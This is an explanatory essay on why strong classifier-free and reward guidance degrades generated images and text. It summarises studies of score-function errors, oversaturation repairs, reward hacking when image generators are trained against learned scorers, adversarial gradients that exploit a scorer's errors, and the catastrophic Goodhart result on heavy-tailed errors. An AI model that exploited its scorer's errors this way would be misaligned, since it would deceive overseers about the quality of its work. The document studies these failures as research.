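Errors that the two predictions share cancel in the second term. If both errors are 0.03 at some pixel, the guided error is 0.03 at any weight. If e_c is 0.03 and e_u is 0.01, the guided error at γ = 7.5 is 0.03 + 6.5 × 0.02 = 0.16. If the errors are independent and typically equal in size, the guided error at that weight is typically about ten times as large as the error in either prediction. CFG usually takes both predictions from one network, which probably makes their errors more alike.

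The weight γ multiplies the correct part of the difference between the two scores as well as the error, so an implied scorer whose gradient is 10% wrong at some point remains 10% wrong there however large γ is. A larger weight can still do more harm late in sampling, when the two exact score functions often become nearly equal. Most of the difference it multiplies may then be error. A larger weight can also move samples to places where the network's errors are larger.

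### Why a small average error gives no protection elsewhere

Training minimises the squared error averaged over noisy training pictures, so an error counts in proportion to how often the pictures it affects appear in training. If one noisy training picture in a trillion falls in a region where the network's error is 1,000, the squared error there is a million but adds only a millionth to the average. If guidance brings half of all samples into that region, the average squared error over guided samples is at least 500,000. In general, the average over guided samples can exceed the training average by a factor as large as the highest ratio of guided-sample density to training density. That ratio can be enormous where training data are almost absent, and collecting more data of the same kind helps little in such regions.

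In *What does guidance do?*, Chidambaram and colleagues base a proof on this weakness. Their data are single numbers, half spread evenly between 1 and 2 (the requested class) and half between −2 and −1. With exact score functions and strong guidance, a deterministic sampler first moves samples far beyond the usual range of noisy data, then brings them back to finish near 2. The return depends on the score functions being accurate in a region that training hardly covers.

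Chidambaram and colleagues kept both score functions exact up to a point R and replaced both with −x beyond it. In their equations, a sample at x moves at speed

x + γ · (conditional score function) + (1 − γ) · (unconditional score function)

Beyond R this is x − γx − (1 − γ)x = 0, so a sample that reaches R stops there, outside the data. As R grows, the average squared error at a given noise level shrinks roughly like R · exp(−R²/2), because noisy data rarely lie beyond R. We can therefore choose R large enough to meet any positive bound on the average error, and a large enough guidance weight will still take nearly every sample to R.

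The proof covers only guidance weights far larger than those people use. It sets R = ln(γ − 1)/32 and requires R to be at least 2, so γ must be at least about 6 × 10²⁷. Chidambaram and colleagues did not try to find a smaller threshold, and they chose the errors to produce the failure. They proved that a low average error cannot guarantee good samples at every weight, but they did not establish whether a real generator fails at a weight of 10.

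Guidance carried the sample beyond R, and it stayed there because of an ordinary error in the generative prior, which does not pull the sample back toward the data. The multiplied term in the error formula is not the cause, because the two altered score functions are equal beyond R and the guidance term is therefore zero. Late in sampling, the guidance term would be nearly zero with exact score functions too.

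Their experiments used weights closer to normal ones. On handwritten digits, the sampling paths swung out and back at large weights, and the digits looked best at γ = 4, the largest weight they tried without a marked swing. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they used a separately trained classifier for guidance and saw no such swing even at a weight of 25. However, pixel values left the permitted range of 0 to 255 as the weight rose, and the images looked best at a weight of 5, the largest at which the values stayed in range. Coarse sampling steps or errors in the classifier could also push pixels out of range, so this result doesn't show that the generator's errors were the cause.

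### Errors that are harmless until guidance moves the samples

An error in a score function can be harmless in the unguided generator but change what it produces under guidance. Such an error acts like a spin applied to a round cloud of points that is densest in the middle. Individual samples move, but as many enter each region as leave it, so the cloud keeps its shape and the unguided generator still produces each kind of picture as often as it should. If guidance has shifted the cloud to one side, the same spin about the old centre moves the whole cloud somewhere else.

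Luo and colleagues made this idea precise by splitting each error into two parts. One is the gradient of some function and generally alters the output even without guidance. The other, w, circulates, which means that

∇ · (p · w) = 0

where p is the density of noisy training pictures. The equation states that w causes no build-up or loss of samples anywhere, as long as the samples have density p. Guided samples have a different density, ρ, and the circulating errors w_c and w_u then change it at the relative rate

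−γ w_c · ∇log(ρ/p_c) − (1 − γ) w_u · ∇log(ρ/p_u)

up to a factor set by the noise schedule. Each gradient points toward places where guided samples have become more common relative to training pictures. An error at right angles to that gradient remains harmless, while an error along it adds or removes samples. The two terms can cancel, so the effect need not grow steadily with γ.

Circulation needs at least two dimensions, so it cannot explain the trap on the number line. A circulating error can be modest everywhere and lie in the middle of the training data, and someone who inspected only unguided samples would see no sign of it.

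To see how much such errors could matter, Luo and colleagues simulated a mixture of five bell curves in 20 dimensions, with one of them as the requested class. They knew the exact score functions and added errors of both kinds. Circulation made up about 47% of the squared error in the conditional score function and between 32% and 38% in the unconditional one. They then compared the output with that of exact CFG at the same weight and divided the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sources:

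| γ | From gradient errors | From circulating errors | Circulating share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.97 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 3.09 | 0.06 | 2% |
| 5 | 3.03 | 0.43 | 12% |
| 10 | 2.74 | 7.83 | 74% |
| 12 | 2.48 | 19.36 | 89% |

The circulating errors hardly mattered at γ = 5 but dominated at γ = 10. The gradient errors' contribution fell slightly, so multiplying an error by the weight doesn't always make the output proportionally worse. In a second simulation, which used skewed distributions instead of bell curves, the circulating share was 68% and 87% at the two largest weights. Luo and colleagues also proved that the share approaches 100% for one family of mixtures and errors. In that family, the circulating error turns part of the guidance push sideways, and a stronger push produces a larger sideways shift.

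These figures show what such errors can do if a network makes them. Luo and colleagues chose the errors themselves, and they discarded samples that reached extreme values, 4.4% of the total at γ = 10. They also redrew one block of starting points after seeing an extreme result, so the divergences are approximate.

To test trained networks, they used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, and raised γ from 1 to 20. Moderate weights sharpened some of the generated cars. At γ = 10 the pictures were heavily saturated and had lost fine detail, and at γ = 20 patches of saturated colour hid much of each car. Two deterministic 40-step samplers produced similar damage, although one corrects every step with a second evaluation of the network. This is mild evidence that coarse steps were not the main cause.

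Luo and colleagues then tried to filter out the circulation. For each network, they trained a replacement whose output is always the gradient of a single learned function. An exact score function is also a gradient, so the replacement's error is the difference between two gradients, which is itself a gradient and cannot circulate. At γ = 1, the original and filtered models produced nearly identical images. At γ = 7.5 and 10, the filtered models kept clearer outlines of aeroplanes, cars and animals in most examples, though saturation and background noise remained at the largest weights.

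The evidence for this remedy consists of small pictures compared by eye, without a measurement of quality, and the replacement may also have changed the gradient errors. However, the close match at γ = 1 makes it less likely that the filtered models were simply better generators.

### What the repairs for saturated colour fix

Other fixes change how the sampler uses the networks' predictions without changing the networks themselves. Dynamic thresholding, introduced in 2022, clips extreme values whatever their source, so it gives little evidence about what caused them.

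A more informative repair comes from Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2024), in *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*. They expressed guidance as a change to the predicted clean picture and split this change into a part parallel to the conditional prediction and a part at right angles to it. When the parallel part points the same way as the prediction, adding it multiplies the whole picture by

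1 + (γ − 1) · (size of the parallel part / size of the prediction)

If the parallel part is 5% as large as the prediction, the factor at γ = 15 is 1.7, much like raising the contrast by 70%. In the demonstration, guidance with only the parallel part raised saturation and changed little else in the picture, while guidance with only the perpendicular part improved the picture without oversaturating it.

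Their method, adaptive projected guidance, shrinks the parallel part, caps the length of the guidance term, and subtracts some of the earlier guidance directions. On Stable Diffusion XL at γ = 15, it reduced average saturation from 0.28 to 0.18. On DiT at γ = 4, recall rose from 0.35 to 0.56, while precision, which measures how realistic individual samples are, fell from 0.92 to 0.89. These results reflect all three changes together, so the projection alone may account for only part of the improvement.

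The same colour problem appears when guidance isn't used to match a caption. Autoguidance replaces the unconditional prediction with that of a weaker generator, so the difference between the two predictions represents the better generator's advantage. In *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026), samples became oversaturated above a weight of about 2, and the parallel part accounted for 50–60% of the guidance term's size. Projection raised the usable weight to between 2.5 and 3. A mistaken idea of what a caption means could hardly be responsible here, so extrapolating beyond a prediction seems to be enough to cause oversaturation.

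Song and Lai (2025), in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, traced the saturation to a picture's low frequencies, which carry broad areas of colour and brightness. The saturation persisted when they removed the high frequencies, which carry edges and texture. Setting the low frequencies to zero where these changed little from step to step reduced the saturation. Zeroing them where they changed quickly did not help and sometimes ruined the picture.

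They attribute this to small adjustments adding up over many steps. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), if guidance adds 0.002 to a pixel at each of 50 steps, the total is 0.1. Multiplying each addition by 10 raises the total to 1, which is enough to turn a black pixel white. Adjustments that keep changing sign mostly cancel out.

In Song and Lai's measurements on Stable Diffusion 2.1, higher saturation did not come with a better match between picture and caption, as rated by a separate network called CLIP. When γ rose from 5 to 15 under ordinary CFG, average saturation rose from 0.32 to 0.39, while the CLIP rating went from 16.75 to 16.63. Damping the slowly changing low frequencies at γ = 15 brought saturation back to 0.32 and left the CLIP rating almost unchanged, at 16.56. It also improved the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when generated pictures resemble real ones more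 closely, from 39.85 to 33.76. At γ = 5, the same correction made that distance slightly worse.

The two kinds of repair overlap only partly. *Guidance in the Frequency Domain Enables High-Fidelity Sampling at Low CFG Scales* (2025) reports that projection still improved colours and removed artifacts when combined with another frequency-based method.

Both repairs work without any information about where the networks are wrong, which suggests that much of the colour damage comes from scaling and accumulation. The networks could still be wrong, because a small, consistent error toward brightness would accumulate in the same way as the exaggeration that occurs with exact score functions. Filtering out circulation mainly preserved shapes and left some saturation, while the other repairs act mainly on colour, so strong guidance probably damages pictures in at least two ways.

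### Exploited errors or unstable sampling

The number-line construction largely fits the claim about learned values. The score functions are accurate on average, but a strong push takes samples to the rare region where they are not. However, the error that causes the failure is in the generative prior, which defenders of diffusion models rely on to keep outputs realistic. The prior is also learned, and its accuracy near the data doesn't guarantee that it can bring a sample back from far away. A planner that relied on a generative model to keep its plans realistic could have the same weakness.

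Circulating errors fit the claim less well. A rating gives each picture one number, so a path that returns to its starting picture must end with the same rating. Following a circulating error around a suitable loop would seem to raise the rating along the way, yet it would end at the same picture. No rating has a gradient like that, so there is no mistaken rating for the sampler to exploit. Strong guidance does make small errors large, as the claim says, but they push samples off course instead of earning them a higher rating, which is closer to an instability of sampling than to reward hacking.

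Any part of e_c − e_u that is a gradient amounts to a mistaken rating, and strong guidance pushes samples toward higher values of that rating. Errors of this kind could give the claim its most direct support from CFG, but the simulated gradient errors did little extra harm as γ rose, and the outside rating from CLIP did not rise with saturation. Neither result settles the question for the rating that CFG implies. A direct test would estimate how much more probable each finished picture is with the caption than without it, then check whether this ratio keeps rising while people judge the pictures to be getting worse.

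## Degradation caused by the scorer's own errors

To test whether a scorer's errors cause the damage, researchers optimize one scorer's rating and have the results judged by people or by scorers not used in the optimization. If the optimized rating rises while the outside judgements fall, the optimizer has probably found pictures that the scorer overrates. If both fall, the optimizer has failed to raise the rating it was optimizing, as guidance did with the diner sign.

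Ratings from outside scorers can be misleading. Two learned scorers with similar training data may share errors, in which case a spoiled picture raises both ratings. Scorers may also measure different things. An object detector that gives a top score to a dull picture of three cups is right about the cups, so a fall in a beauty rating would show only that the detector's rating is narrow.

### Training a generator on one rating at a time

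Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, ran this kind of test on Janus-Pro, a model that generates pictures from text. They used reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of pictures that get high ratings. They trained one copy on HPS, a network that predicts which pictures people prefer, another on Grounding DINO, an object detector, and a third on ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. They trained a fourth on both HPS and the detector. Training ran for about 3,000 steps, during which they tracked eight ratings.

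Each copy trained on a single reward improved on its own rating. The copies trained on the detector and on ORM got worse on HPS and on two ratings of visual quality. The HPS copy gained on HPS and an aesthetic rating but lost on object placement and prompt match. Three broader ratings did not rise consistently under any reward. Training on the combined reward gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the pictures still looked unrealistic and oversaturated.

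The HPS curves stop at 1,200 steps because the copy's ratings began to collapse soon after. If its HPS rating also collapsed, the cause was a breakdown in training rather than overoptimization.

The pictures changed in ways that matched the rewards. The HPS copy produced vivid backgrounds and striking colours, while the detector and ORM copies produced simple scenes built around one object. But every reward led to similar structural defects, including warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues concluded that the scorers all miss defects in local structure.

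### Whether the scorers can detect the defects

They checked this with 202 pairs of pictures. The pictures in each pair had the same prompt, and people had judged one to be free of artifacts and the other to contain them. A scorer got 1 point for rating the clean picture higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for rating the damaged one higher.

| Scorer | Accuracy | Clean picture higher | Damaged picture higher | Tie |
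|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 0.42 | 84 | 118 | 0 |
| HPS | 0.53 | 108 | 94 | 0 |
| ORM | 0.56 | 39 | 14 | 149 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.58 | 46 | 13 | 143 |
| ImageReward | 0.68 | 133 | 62 | 7 |
| ArtifactReward | 0.80 | 161 | 39 | 2 |

The accuracies don't separate ties from wrong choices, a difference that matters for the claim about learned values. Grounding DINO and ORM usually gave both pictures the same rating, and when they did distinguish them, they were right about three times in four. Optimizing such a scorer would do little to make the generator remove a defect, but there is no obvious reason it would add one. HPS did about as well as chance. Aesthetic Score rated the damaged picture higher in 58% of pairs, so optimizing it could favour whatever distinguishes the damaged pictures.

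ArtifactReward is Hong and colleagues' own scorer. It puts a question about unrealistic artifacts to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, and the rating is

p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

where "no" means that the picture has no artifacts. An automatic procedure reworded the question until the answers separated clean pictures from damaged ones, using about 200 labelled examples. If some of those examples also appear among the 202 pairs, the accuracy of 0.80 is too flattering.

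Adding ArtifactReward to the training reward tests the scorers' role more directly, because it changes what the optimizer aims at and leaves the optimizer alone. Hong and colleagues trained two sizes of Janus-Pro, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. GPT-4o, a model that took no part in the training, then rated pictures for realism, consistency with the prompt and aesthetic quality:

| Training reward | Realism, 1B | Realism, 7B | Consistency, 7B | Aesthetic, 7B |
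|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | 0.547 | 0.434 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.475 | 0.416 | 0.653 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.576 | 0.661 | 0.426 | 0.582 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.517 | 0.445 | 0.544 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.580 | 0.442 | 0.598 |

The larger model trained on HPS is a fairly clear case of overoptimization. Its HPS score rose, but its realism and consistency fell below those of the untrained model. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism well above its starting level, which is good evidence that the problem was in what HPS measured. The extra term reduced aesthetic quality somewhat, and consistency remained slightly below its starting level.

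The same explanation fits the smaller model less well. GPT-4o rated it as more realistic after training on any of the rewards than before. Its pictures still contained structural defects, but the model makes those before reward training too. Hong and colleagues report that none of the ordinary rewards meaningfully increased the ArtifactReward rating during training, so the defects persisted, but this does not show that optimization created them. Some of what they call reward hacking may be a failure to repair existing faults.

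GPT-4o is also a learned scorer, and it may identify artifacts by some of the same features as Qwen. A survey of people would have been better evidence.

### What carries over from training to guidance

Optimization in these experiments changed the generator's weights, while guidance changes only the sampling steps. But if training penalizes divergence from the original model, its ideal result is the reward tilt, the same distribution that reward guidance targets. Both methods therefore risk favoring kinds of pictures that the scorer overrates.

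However, the hazard may not appear at the same optimization strength in training as in guidance. A training run makes thousands of updates and can move much further from the prior than a few dozen guided steps can. But guidance uses detailed information that Hong and colleagues' training did not need. In the usual method, as *RadAG* (2026) describes it, each step follows the gradient of the predicted finished picture's rating, which gives a direction of change for every part of the sample. Reinforcement learning needs only the ratings of finished pictures, so it would have more trouble finding a precise pattern of tiny changes.

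Two papers offer some direct evidence of scorer errors during guidance. *Stein Diffusion Guidance* (2025) notes that scorers trained on clean data are reliable only near that data, and that guided sampling can move away from it. In its experiments, guidance without a correction produced inflated ratings. *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) shows a row of pictures in which artifacts grow as reward guidance gets stronger, and calls such guidance adversarial. These pictures alone are weak evidence of scorer error, because the one-particle approximation discussed earlier can make strong guidance go wrong even when the scorer is exact.

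### Why gradients find a scorer's errors

An adversarial attack is a small change to an input, often too small for people to notice, that drastically changes a network's output. Such a change can work by adding up many tiny effects. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 colour values. Suppose colours run from 0 to 1 and the scorer's rating has a slope of 0.01, up or down, with respect to each value. Moving every value by 0.001 in the favourable direction raises the rating by about 7.9. Moving every value by 0.001 in a random direction typically changes the rating by only about 0.009, because most of the effects cancel. A test that added random noise would therefore make the scorer look very stable.

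Ordinary training does little to control these slopes. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) cites a proof that a classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily while its training loss and accuracy stay the same. For example, adding a ripple with an amplitude of 0.001 and a frequency of 100,000 radians per unit of distance changes the classifier's output by at most 0.001, but it changes the slope, which a guided sampler uses, by up to 100.

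Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, argue that reward hacking in image generators is a form of adversarial attack. They studied training methods that pass the scorer's gradient back into the generator's weights, which makes them closer to guidance than Hong and colleagues' method. They measured the sharpness of a rating r by how far it drops within a small distance ρ of a generated picture:

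sharpness = average of [ r(x) − lowest r within distance ρ of x ]

If a tiny change can greatly lower a picture's rating, the rating probably depended on details that people would not care about. Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to raise HPS and tracked two other preference scorers, PickScore and ImageReward. Sharpness, the rating's sensitivity to such changes, had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. These correlations come from measurements taken during training, and any two quantities that drift steadily over that time will correlate, so they do not show that sharpness caused the loss of quality.

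Their remedy provides a better test. They replaced the rating of a picture with an estimate of the lowest rating nearby:

r( x − ρ · ∇r(x) / ‖∇r(x)‖ )

They also applied a similar small disturbance to the generator's weights. A picture then gets a high rating only if its neighbours do too. On a standard set of prompts, the training method AlignProp had raised HPS from 23.57 to 24.93, while PickScore fell from 20.55 to 20.21. With the flattened rating, HPS reached 32.02 and PickScore reached 21.53. Seventeen people also compared pictures from two larger generators, and preferred the flattened version on visual quality 57% to 65% of the time. Kim and Sim call this study too small for firm conclusions.

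The large rise in HPS itself is odd. If the original method had been raising HPS efficiently by exploiting fragile errors, removing those errors should have made a high HPS rating harder to reach. Perhaps following the sharp gradients was a poor way to raise even HPS, so part of the improvement came from better optimization. The damage was also less widespread than the comparison with attacks might suggest. Another method, ReFL, raised HPS from 23.57 to 34.95 without any flattening, and both outside ratings rose too. However, all three scorers predict human preferences, so they may share some errors.

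CFG fits this account of adversarial gradients less easily. Ho and Salimans (2022) argued in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* that CFG is not a gradient attack on a classifier, because its steps come from an unconstrained generator and need not be the gradient of any classifier. For the same reason, garish CFG pictures are poor evidence of an attack on a learned scorer.

### Robust classifiers as guides

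If fragile gradients cause the degradation, a classifier that is harder to fool should make a better guide. Researchers build such classifiers by adversarial training, in which they alter each training picture to fool the classifier, then train it to give the right answer anyway. Adjusting a picture to raise this kind of classifier's confidence in "dog" tends to produce recognisable dog features, while the same procedure with an ordinary classifier often adds something close to noise.

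Kawar and colleagues trained a robust classifier on noisy pictures, as diffusion guidance requires, and compared it with an ordinary one on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels. The Fréchet distance to real pictures was 5.91 without guidance, 2.97 with the ordinary classifier and 2.85 with the robust one. Switching from the ordinary classifier to the robust one raised precision from 0.78 to 0.82 and lowered recall from 0.59 to 0.56.

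The Fréchet distance depends on another image classifier, Inception. Gradients from an ordinary classifier might fool Inception too, which would improve the measured quality without improving the pictures. Kawar and colleagues therefore showed people 200 pairs of pictures, each pair made from the same random noise. In 61.5% of pairs, most raters who picked a side favoured the robust classifier's picture; in 31.5%, most favoured the ordinary classifier's, and the rest were ties.

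This advantage is real but moderate, and it appeared at low guidance weights. The robust classifier did best at λ = 1, the value that Bayes' rule prescribes, while the ordinary one did best at 0.5. The better scorer seems to have raised the best weight, as optimists about scaling scorers would hope. But robust classifiers may also be less confident and have smaller gradients, in which case a weight of 1 might push no harder than 0.5 did with the ordinary classifier.

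*Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (2024) generated images from classifier gradients alone, without a diffusion model, and found that off-the-shelf classifiers were more prone to adversarial gradients than ordinary classifiers trained on noisy images. Training on noise seems to smooth out some of these gradients. Most preference scorers have no such training, so results from classifier guidance may understate the risk of adversarial gradients in the scorers commonly used for reward guidance.

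### The prior as a brake

The generative prior limits the damage from all these errors. Adversarial noise patterns are extremely rare in photographs, so at moderate guidance weights the prior should keep most of them out.

A critic in the faces dispute objected that the brake trades quality for typicality. Faces are common in the training data, so a generator can draw good ones while staying close to its prior. The critic predicted that if engineers trained a diffusion model on every kind of picture except those containing faces, then guided it with a face classifier, getting good faces that were not weird and nightmarish would be very fiddly or impossible. The critic also argued that most good futures look weird from the present, so a planner held close to familiar plans could not reach them.

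The experiments described so far don't test this prediction, because their generators were trained on the kinds of things they had to generate. According to the tilt formula, the result would depend on how often the unguided model produces each pattern and how highly the classifier rates it. Suppose the model trained without faces produces a good face once in a trillion samples, and some other pattern that the classifier rates just as highly once in a million. Guidance multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so the other pattern remains a million times as common as the face at any guidance weight. If the classifier instead correctly rates real faces 5 points higher, they become as common as the other pattern at a weight of λ = 2.8 and more common above that.

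Leaving faces out of the training data therefore makes the prior favour the impostors over real faces, and only the scorer can correct this. The objection seems right that the prior protects less the further the goal is from familiar examples, but a sufficiently accurate scorer could still guide the sampler to the goal. Separately, the sampler might fail because the generator's score function would be untrained near faces.

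A defender of diffusion models replied that a planning system would retrain its generative model on its own output and gradually learn to do new things, as people do. This helps if the system learns which attempts really worked. If it only retrains on samples that the same scorer rated highly, the brake loosens. Training perfectly on the tilted distribution and then applying the same tilt again gives

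p(x) · exp(λ · r(x)) · exp(λ · r(x)) = p(x) · exp(2λ · r(x))

up to a constant. Ten such rounds amount to guidance at ten times the original weight, even though each round stays close to the one before.

### Heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors

How well the brake works also depends on how common very large errors are. Write the rating as V = U + E, true value plus error, as in the discussion of extremal Goodhart. The error is heavy-tailed if

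e^(tx) · P(E > x) → ∞ as x grows, for every t > 0

This means that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential. Otherwise the error is light-tailed.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that limiting divergence from the prior does not protect against heavy-tailed errors. For any target rating and any positive limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, some policy reaches the target within the limit. If true value is light-tailed, such a policy can have an enormous average rating and still be no better than the original model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

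The construction is simple. Take a small share a of the output and move it to cases whose errors exceed some threshold x. The cost in divergence is roughly a · ln(a / P(E > x)), while the gain in average rating is roughly a times the size of those errors. The table gives the cost of raising the average rating by 10 in this way for a heavy-tailed error, with P(E > x) = 1/x³, and a light-tailed one, with P(E > x) = e^(−x):

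| Error distribution | Threshold x | Share of output moved | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed | 1,000 | 0.67% | 0.098 |
| Heavy-tailed | 1,000,000 | 0.00067% | 0.00019 |
| Light-tailed | 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 |
| Light-tailed | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10.0 |

With heavy tails, the KL divergence falls toward zero as the chosen errors become more extreme. The other 99.999% of the output stays almost unchanged, so people who looked at a few thousand samples would probably see no difference. With light tails, the KL divergence stays near 10, and the minimum for reaching the same average by any method is about 7.6.

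The earlier threshold weight for freak images, ln(1/f) / Δ, leads to the same conclusion. For a heavy-tailed error of size x, the threshold is 3 ln(x) / x, which falls toward zero as errors get larger, so no positive weight is safe. For bell-curve errors it is roughly x/2, so the largest errors take over last as the weight increases.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then the best policy's average true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens. This extends the earlier result for bell curves to other light-tailed errors. Under slightly stronger assumptions, they found a similar contrast for an optimizer that accepts any option rated above a threshold, so the contrast does not depend on the particular penalty.

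The theorem as stated does not apply to a scorer with a highest possible rating, because its ratings cannot be heavy-tailed. Capping ratings could therefore prevent this kind of failure, but it has a drawback when true value is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account if its reward were capped.

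### Why light-tailed scorers can still fail

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the ratings of two text scorers, one based on the 1.4-billion-parameter model Pythia and the other a 7-billion-parameter model, Starling. Starling's ratings of 16,000 passages written by a chat model roughly followed a bell curve, as did the Pythia scorer's ratings of random strings of tokens. The distribution of Starling's ratings of random strings was less clear but also compatible with light tails.

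Sampling seldom reaches the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would rate very highly. The best one they found was so improbable under the chat model that producing it 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.35, and doing so would raise the average rating by less than 0.03. Keeping only the best-rated of about 600,000 ordinary passages would raise the rating far more for the same divergence. A stronger search might find worse cases, and light-tailed ratings suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too.

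Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already reported overoptimization in 2022, although the encouraging theorem would seem to rule it out if errors in practice are light-tailed. According to Kwa and colleagues' summary of that work, a language model optimized against a learned scorer eventually got worse by the true measure when it was allowed to diverge too far from its starting point. Hong and colleagues' curves show a similar split in image generators, with one rating rising while others fall.

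Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and true value are not independent. In their example, true value follows a standard normal distribution, and the scorer is exact except for options whose true value lies between −1 and 1, where its errors are normally distributed with variance 4. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value, but very high ratings nearly always go to middling options with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues say that the expected true value of the top-rated options tends to 0, while a direct calculation gives 1. Either way, expected true value levels off as the rating rises.

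In image generators, the dependence could be more harmful than in that example, because the feature that causes the mistaken rating may itself lower quality. HPS gives higher ratings to vivid colour, which improves many pictures up to a point. Past that point, each increase in saturation can raise the rating while making the picture worse. This kind of error doesn't require rare images or invisible noise, and the prior offers only limited protection against it because slightly too colourful pictures are common in the training data.

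## Strong guidance in text generation

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token and drawing one. Text therefore has no colour values that a sampler could push out of range, or shift by a thousandth to get a falsely high score. If strong guidance also damages text, causes specific to images can't be the only ones.

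### Classifier-free guidance on the next token

Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, applied CFG to ordinary language models. The model computes the probability of each next token w twice, once with the prompt (p_c) and once with only the text written so far (p_u). The sampler then combines the logarithms:

log p_u(w) + γ · [ log p_c(w) − log p_u(w) ]

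and rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. In practice it works with logits, the network's raw outputs, which differ from log probabilities only by a constant that the rescaling removes. The method needs no special training, because a language model can continue a text whether or not the prompt comes before it.

Suppose the prompt asks for a story about a dragon in Paris, the text so far ends with "It circled the", and only three tokens could come next:

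| Next token | Without the prompt | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tower | 40% | 60% | 65.2% | 0.09% |
| city | 59.9% | 38% | 26.9% | 0.002% |
| dragon | 0.1% | 2% | 7.9% | 99.9% |

"It" is the dragon, so "It circled the dragon" is a poor continuation, and the prompted model gives "dragon" a probability of only 2%. But the prompt makes "dragon" 20 times as likely as it is without the prompt, and "tower" only 1.5 times as likely. At γ = 5, the sampler multiplies the prompted probabilities by the fourth powers of these ratios, 160,000 for "dragon" and about 5 for "tower". "Dragon" becomes more likely than "tower" when γ exceeds about 2.3.

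This failure can happen even when the implied scorer is accurate. The word "dragon" is strong evidence that the prompt was about a dragon, just as extreme colour may be strong evidence that a picture shows a parrot. But errors can make the failure worse. If the model estimates the unprompted probability of "dragon" as 0.1% when the true value is 0.2%, the error multiplies the word's relative weight by 16 at γ = 5.

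Text CFG also uses its own approximation. Sanchez and colleagues treat guiding each token as equivalent to guiding the probability of the whole text, but the two generally differ because the rescaling at each step depends on the words already chosen. As with images, a decline under CFG could therefore come from exaggeration, from errors in the model or from the sampler.

### Measured quality at different weights

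On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming tasks, Sanchez and colleagues found that the best weight was only slightly above 1. These are their results for CodeGen-350M, a small model trained to write code. The last column gives the share of tasks for which at least one of 100 programs passed the tests.

| γ | One program | Any of 100 programs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 11.0% | 22.0% |
| 1.1 | 11.8% | 20.1% |
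| 1.5 | 10.9% | 18.3% |
| 2.0 | 8.6% | 17.6% |

The share of tasks solved by at least one of 100 programs fell as soon as guidance began, which fits a loss of variety. The guided model never solved some tasks that the unguided model had occasionally solved.

On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, small guidance weights improved accuracy. Large weights still produced answers in a valid format, but more of them were wrong. This resembles an image that fits its caption but has lost quality, although Sanchez and colleagues did not measure the implied rating.

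Larger weights worked in a chatbot experiment. Sanchez and colleagues contrasted an instruction such as "write a sad response" with the chatbot's default instruction, and collected 611 votes from 71 people. At γ = 3, people judged the guided answer better at following the instruction 75% of the time, and it was no less relevant to the user's question. Relevance began to decline at γ = 4. The usable range evidently depends on the task and on what the sampler contrasts.

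Later work finds a similar rise and fall in diffusion language models, which produce text by removing noise. *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that several quality measures improved as the guidance weight rose above 1, then declined, while diversity fell. These models predict continuous vectors that stand for words, and guidance can amplify the gap between a predicted vector and the right one. A schedule that reduced guidance during sampling allowed higher weights and reached higher peak quality, though it wasn't better throughout.

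Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, found that CFG helped chatbots follow developers' standing instructions. They added a threshold that blocks tokens with a low probability under the model's ordinary predictions, however strong the guidance. In the dragon example, removing any token less than a tenth as likely as the prompted model's top token would exclude "dragon" at every weight.

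*Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that CFG is not widely used to generate text with large, current language models. Developers more often generate several answers and use a learned scorer to choose one. The limited use of CFG is one reason there is little evidence about it in these models.

### Reward-guided decoding and best-of-n

Reward-guided decoding uses a learned scorer to change the next-token probabilities. To sample exactly from the reward tilt, it would weight each token by the same average that exact reward guidance needs for images, taken over the possible continuations after that token. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) points out that computing the exact tilt requires a sum over all of these continuations. With 50,000 possible tokens and 20 left to write, there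 are about 10⁹⁴ of them. Practical methods must estimate the average, for example by rating unfinished answers, so their failures may again come from the approximation.

Best-of-n, which keeps the highest-rated of n finished samples, avoids the problem because the scorer sees only complete answers written by the unguided model.

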